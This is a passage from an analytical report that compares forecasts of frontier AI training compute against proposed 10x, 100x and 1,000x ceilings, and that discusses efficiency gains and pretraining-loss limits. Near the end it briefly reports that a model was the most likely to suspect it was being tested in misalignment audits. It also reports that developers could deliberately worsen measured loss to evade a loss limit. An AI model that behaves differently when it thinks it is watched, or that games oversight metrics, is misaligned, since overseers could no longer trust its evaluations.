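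After adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need, the researchers halved the largest cluster in the aggressive scenario, which had been worth about $2 trillion, and cut the largest in the median scenario by a third. Even then, the aggressive scenario requires about 700 GW for training in 2030 and up to $13 trillion of hardware, almost half of US GDP. They consider this scenario plausible but unlikely, and its dates are best read as the earliest possible.

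### From the world's computing to the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI computing, assigned part of it to training released models, and divided that part among models of different sizes. They ran this simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median number of models above each level by the end of the year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

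| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Above 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0 to 8) |
| Above 10^29 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total computing grows 4.1x a year in the median case. This is a weighted average of 3.4x, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3x, the historical growth in training compute, with the forecast given three times the weight. Training gets 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

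The least certain input is the largest model's share of all the compute used to train that year's released models. It was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 but only about 10% for the largest model of 2024. Kumar and Manning let it vary from about 5% to 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. All the models in their data for 2023 took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP together, so the median inputs give a largest run in 2028 of roughly

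1.35 × 10^26 × 4.1^5 × (30 ÷ 40) × 0.16 = 2 × 10^28 FLOP

That means the largest run would pass the 10x ceiling in 2027 or 2028 and the 100x ceiling after the forecast ends. With a share of 50%, it would pass the 100x ceiling in 2028, and with 5% it would barely pass the 10x ceiling.

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the observed counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from those same years, and some intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

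### Counting the chips in each generation of clusters

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) takes the largest cluster available to one developer in each generation of hardware and calculates how much computation it could do in three and a half months at 40% utilisation.

| Year | Cluster | Cost | Possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4 to $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
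| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 to $28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | next generation | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

Cluster speed grows 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026. At that pace, a 2030 cluster would cost about $770 billion, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, growth would fall to 1.4x a year, the rate at which computing per dollar improves. The 2026 cluster falls just short of the 10x ceiling, so a run could pass it in 2027. The 2028 cluster matches the 100x ceiling exactly. Growing another tenfold at 1.4x a year takes almost seven years, so a cluster would reach the 1,000x ceiling around 2035.

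Commenters thought the slowdown would be milder. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x, which would bring the last date forward to about 2033. Another pointed out that much of a cluster's price is Nvidia's profit, which could shrink. Nesov replied that cutting costs by 60%, about the most that lower margins could achieve, would be a one-time saving of only 2.8 years.

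Nesov also expected text to run short sooner than Epoch AI did. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the usual formula for training compute becomes

training compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per parameter

Epoch AI's estimate assumes about 20 tokens per parameter. But Nesov estimated that the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter for models that use only about 3% of their parameters on each token. At that ratio, the 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would support a run of only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, barely above the 10x ceiling. Developers can repeat data about five times with little loss, which would raise the limit to 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP. One commenter doubted that this would work for today's datasets, since the supporting experiments used less than a trillion tokens. Developers short of text could use the compute for video or reinforcement learning instead, so a text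 shortage would affect what a large run achieves more than whether it is possible.

Nesov's hardware forecast for 2026 was very accurate. Nesov expected the cluster at OpenAI's Abilene site, which now has 400,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about a million H100s. But OpenAI reported using only a little over 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, and that run was probably less than half the size Nesov estimated the cluster could train.

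### What older forecasts implied for 2024 to 2026

The best-known early trend comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It suggested that this growth could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends couldn't show for how long.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) soon questioned whether anyone could afford such growth in compute. According to Scharre, Carey calculated that the largest training run would cost $20 billion by 2021 or 2022, about the most a private company could pay, and $200 billion a year or two later.

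Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, projected that if computing prices stayed constant, a training run that kept up with the growth trend in compute would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If prices halved every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to last two to three more years at most and suspected that it had already ended, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

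Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth in a study published two months later. According to Scharre's summary, they used 98 leading models and found that compute had doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every ten months.

The table extends these trends and compares them with the largest known runs. The OpenAI row uses Lohn and Musser's version of the trend line, the Sevilla rows start from GPT-3, and the Scharre rows use whole years.

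| Forecast | End of 2024 | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.4-month doubling | 1.3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^30 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, six-month doubling | 1.7 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ten-month doubling | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Scharre, trend | 2.3 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Scharre, with limits | 1.8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
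| Largest known run | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra, pretraining) |

If OpenAI's trend had continued, someone would have reached the 1,000x ceiling in July 2025. The largest known training run that month, Grok 4, was a thousand times smaller than that. The projection based on a six-month doubling time was close, but the one based on a ten-month doubling time, which was supposed to describe the very largest models, was more than 20 times too low.

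Scharre's limited projection is the closest match for 2025 and 2026, but partly by luck. In it, growth in training compute slows because companies run short of money, whereas OpenAI could have afforded a much larger run in 2025 and chose a smaller model for other reasons. A good match over two years is weak evidence that the projection will hold in 2032.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of cost also did well. According to Scharre, Cotra expected the largest training runs of 2025 to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

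### Why the forecasts went wrong

The largest errors came from treating a short period of unusual growth as permanent. OpenAI's data covered six years in which researchers went from training on a few chips to training on hundreds or more. That increase was quick and cheap while the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, but nobody could repeat it every year. The ten-month doubling was also based on only a few years of data, and Epoch AI had revised it to seven months by 2023, using more models. A negotiator who trusted the ten-month figure in 2022 would have expected a limit at today's 10x ceiling to last until 2032, about four years longer than now seems likely.

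Similarly, the slow growth of 2025 is weak evidence for a lower long-term rate, because it lasted about a year and had several causes specific to that year.

People who predicted limits were usually right that growth would slow but expected too little growth afterwards. Lohn and Musser correctly said that the 3.4-month doubling would end. They also guessed that GPT-4 would take at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate. But they expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms than on larger runs, whereas the largest run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. They thought coordinating the chips was perhaps the main obstacle to larger models when a leading model trained on 4,480 GPUs, but Astra later used more than 20 times as many. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which outlines a later paper from the same centre, again describes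 demand for the largest models as slowing.

Their argument against the old trend holds despite a large error in their estimate of chip supply. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, while Epoch AI cites Nvidia shipments of only 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, a tenfold error moves the projected date by less than a year. At today's slower growth, the same error would move it by 17 months, so current forecasts depend more on an accurate supply estimate.

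Secrecy makes the newer forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's median scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Public evidence supports perhaps four (Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra). Either the forecast was much too high or most of the models are missing from the public record. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is evidence for the first explanation, but it covers only one company and so doesn't settle the question.

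The agreement among the newer studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Scharre, Kumar and Manning, and Epoch AI all rely on Epoch AI's database, so an error there would affect them all. Nesov's estimates come mainly from hardware and are more independent, but they assume that a developer uses a whole cluster for one run. The studies differ most on the 1,000x ceiling because they disagree about how much companies will spend after 2028, which data on past runs can't settle.

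### Dates for each ceiling

The dates for the older trends show what a reader would have expected at the time. Lohn and Musser are missing because they gave no growth rate to replace the one they rejected.

| Study | Date made | 10x ceiling | 100x ceiling | 1,000x ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trend extended | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, six-month doubling | 2022 | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
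| Sevilla and colleagues, ten-month doubling | 2022 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| Scharre, trend | March 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Scharre, with limits | March 2024 | 2028 | 2032 | about 2039 |
| Epoch AI, fourfold growth | 2024 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Kumar and Manning, median | April 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | after 2028 | after 2028 |
| Nesov | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | about 2035 |
| Epoch AI, conservative | May 2025 | 2028 | early 2030s | about 2040 |
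| Epoch AI, median | May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | 2029 | about 2031 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | May 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | 2028 | 2029 or 2030 |

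## How better training methods change what a ceiling allows

Developers get more out of each FLOP every year. Models would therefore improve faster during the years of headroom than they would from larger runs alone, and they would keep improving after runs reached the ceiling.

### Effective compute

When a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer can train an equally good model with half the FLOP. Or it can use as many FLOP as before and get a result that used to take twice as many. Effective compute combines growth in run size and better methods in one number:

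effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Better training data counts towards the efficiency gain as well as better algorithms, as an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. The largest run reaches the 10x ceiling after 1.43 years. By then methods are 3^1.43, or 4.8, times as efficient, so the run has 48 times the effective compute of a baseline run today. For a ceiling M times the frontier, compute growth of g and efficiency growth of e, the multiple is

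M × e^(log(M) ÷ log(g))

The table keeps compute growth at fivefold a year and varies the growth in efficiency.

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | At the 10x ceiling | At the 100x ceiling | At the 1,000x ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | low end of Epoch AI's range | 27 | 730 | 20,000 |
| 3x | usual figure for pretraining | 48 | 2,300 | 110,000 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 270 | 73,000 | 20 million |
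| 50x | high end of Epoch AI's range | 2,700 | 7.3 million | 20 billion |

Raw training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If efficiency also tripled each year over that period, effective compute grew about 1,600-fold. A developer that reached the 100x ceiling at the same rate would have made slightly more than one further jump of that size.

Shortages of chips or power add years of headroom, but training methods keep improving during those years. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a run at the 1,000x ceiling would have about 4 million times today's effective compute instead of 110,000 times.

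Once runs reached a ceiling, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, or about 40% of the old pace in orders of magnitude. After about two years at the 10x ceiling, developers could stay within it and get results that would have required ten times as much compute when they first reached it.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses it as the standard figure for pretraining.

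The evidence for any single rate of improvement is poor. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error margins. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to measure a long trend. Some statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The essay's author made that assumption in an earlier paper, and reports a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

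In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies gains of 2x to 5x a year from better training methods. For all stages of training together, the author's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

Controlled experiments give a lower figure, though only for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of 1.9x a year. Patel and Han think careful filtering of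 data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data.

Some methods also bring larger efficiency gains at larger scale. In one study that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some measured progress may therefore come from running old inventions at larger scale. A ceiling would stop that source of progress, so efficiency could grow more slowly once developers reached the ceiling. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect of scale to distort AI companies' own figures only slightly, because they probably measure their progress every few months.

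### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Two developers recently released a measure of how good their pretraining has become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

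Most of the improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

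Anthropic followed with its own figures on December 4. The table lists some of both companies' losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The companies measured loss on different data, so one company's losses can't be compared with the other's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
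| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's acceleration is less clear. According to figures in 机器之心, its models' loss fell about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From April to November 2026, counting an unreleased internal model, it fell 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast.

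The exact size of OpenAI's break is open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later speed-up.

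The capability indices kept by Epoch AI and METR have no matching break either. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied everything it had learned to larger runs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as produced by two years of research coming together. The model's date is close to that of METR's break. Mowshowitz also sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI's training runs also fit this explanation,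 with a smaller model in 2025 and its largest in 2026.

Better methods explain more of the change at Anthropic, where most of the 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier and belongs to a larger class of model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov takes Opus 5.5's loss as a sign of new methods, and guesses that they roughly tripled effective compute. If he is right and Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could train an equally good model with about 10^26.

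AI systems may have helped to find those methods. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has probably passed that point. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page that still gets new posts, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, before coding agents were much use, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both jumps could come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning would explain the scores but not the fall in loss, because it comes after the stage that loss measures.

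The catch-up explanation is strongest for OpenAI, but it includes two years of better methods, so it is unclear how much came from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would largely settle the question. The answer matters for a ceiling because larger runs use up headroom and better methods do not. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

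### Limiting loss instead of FLOP

A limit on loss could account for better methods, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. He also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

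Kaplan's last objection is that developers would turn to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

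A FLOP ceiling that counts every stage of training avoids much of this, but Kaplan doubts that run size is a good measure either. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even with no limits on its research. The 10x ceiling, the lowest of the three, is 50 times that, so if Kaplan is right, it might never constrain such a developer. The forecast comes from a company that believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but the company's disclosed runs give the forecast some support.

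In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss by fitting the capability scores of 19 freely downloadable reasoning models to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models, so a limit would at most halve the pace (95% interval 35% to 75% of the old pace). This estimate doesn't apply directly to a FLOP ceiling, which would let loss keep falling as methods improved but would restrict reinforcement learning more than a loss limit would.

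### Whether efficiency brings a ceiling closer

A developer with a fixed goal would use better methods to save compute. Suppose it wants effective compute to grow tenfold a year. If efficiency triples each year, the compute used in its training runs must grow 3.3-fold a year, and it reaches the 10x ceiling in 1.9 years. If efficiency grows fivefold each year, training compute needs only to double annually, and it reaches the ceiling in 3.3 years. GPT-5 shows that developers sometimes use better methods to save compute.

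But developers in a race rarely have a fixed goal. Frontier training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024 even though methods were improving quickly. A better method makes each FLOP more useful, and if it works best at large scale, it gives developers a direct reason to train larger models. Patel and Han argue that changes to model design mattered mostly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training failures and easing memory shortages.

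On balance, better methods probably postpone some large runs without removing the reason for them.

The type of limit also affects what happens if governments later lift it. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a limit on loss, developers would accumulate methods they couldn't fully use, and a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly. Under a FLOP ceiling, developers could use new methods at once, but their unused capacity for larger runs would grow. If the largest run they could carry out kept growing fivefold a year, lifting the ceiling two years after they reached it would allow a 25-fold jump in run size.

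### Whether a ceiling would slow the methods themselves

Researchers need compute to develop new methods, so a strict enough cap might slow them down. Barnett tested this on 36 pretraining innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in just over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

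Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have fit under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have fit under a cap of eight H100s. These caps would cover all of a researcher's or company's computing over a given period, so they are far stricter than a ceiling on single models.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used is growing by about 2.5x a year. If that trend continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and would not reach even the 10x ceiling until about 2037.

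The study probably understates how much compute developers use, because it leaves out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale and the private work of closed developers. It also covers only pretraining. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would look for experiments that need less compute. The three ceilings would therefore do little to slow the search for better methods, except for those whose benefits appear only in runs larger than the ceilings allow.
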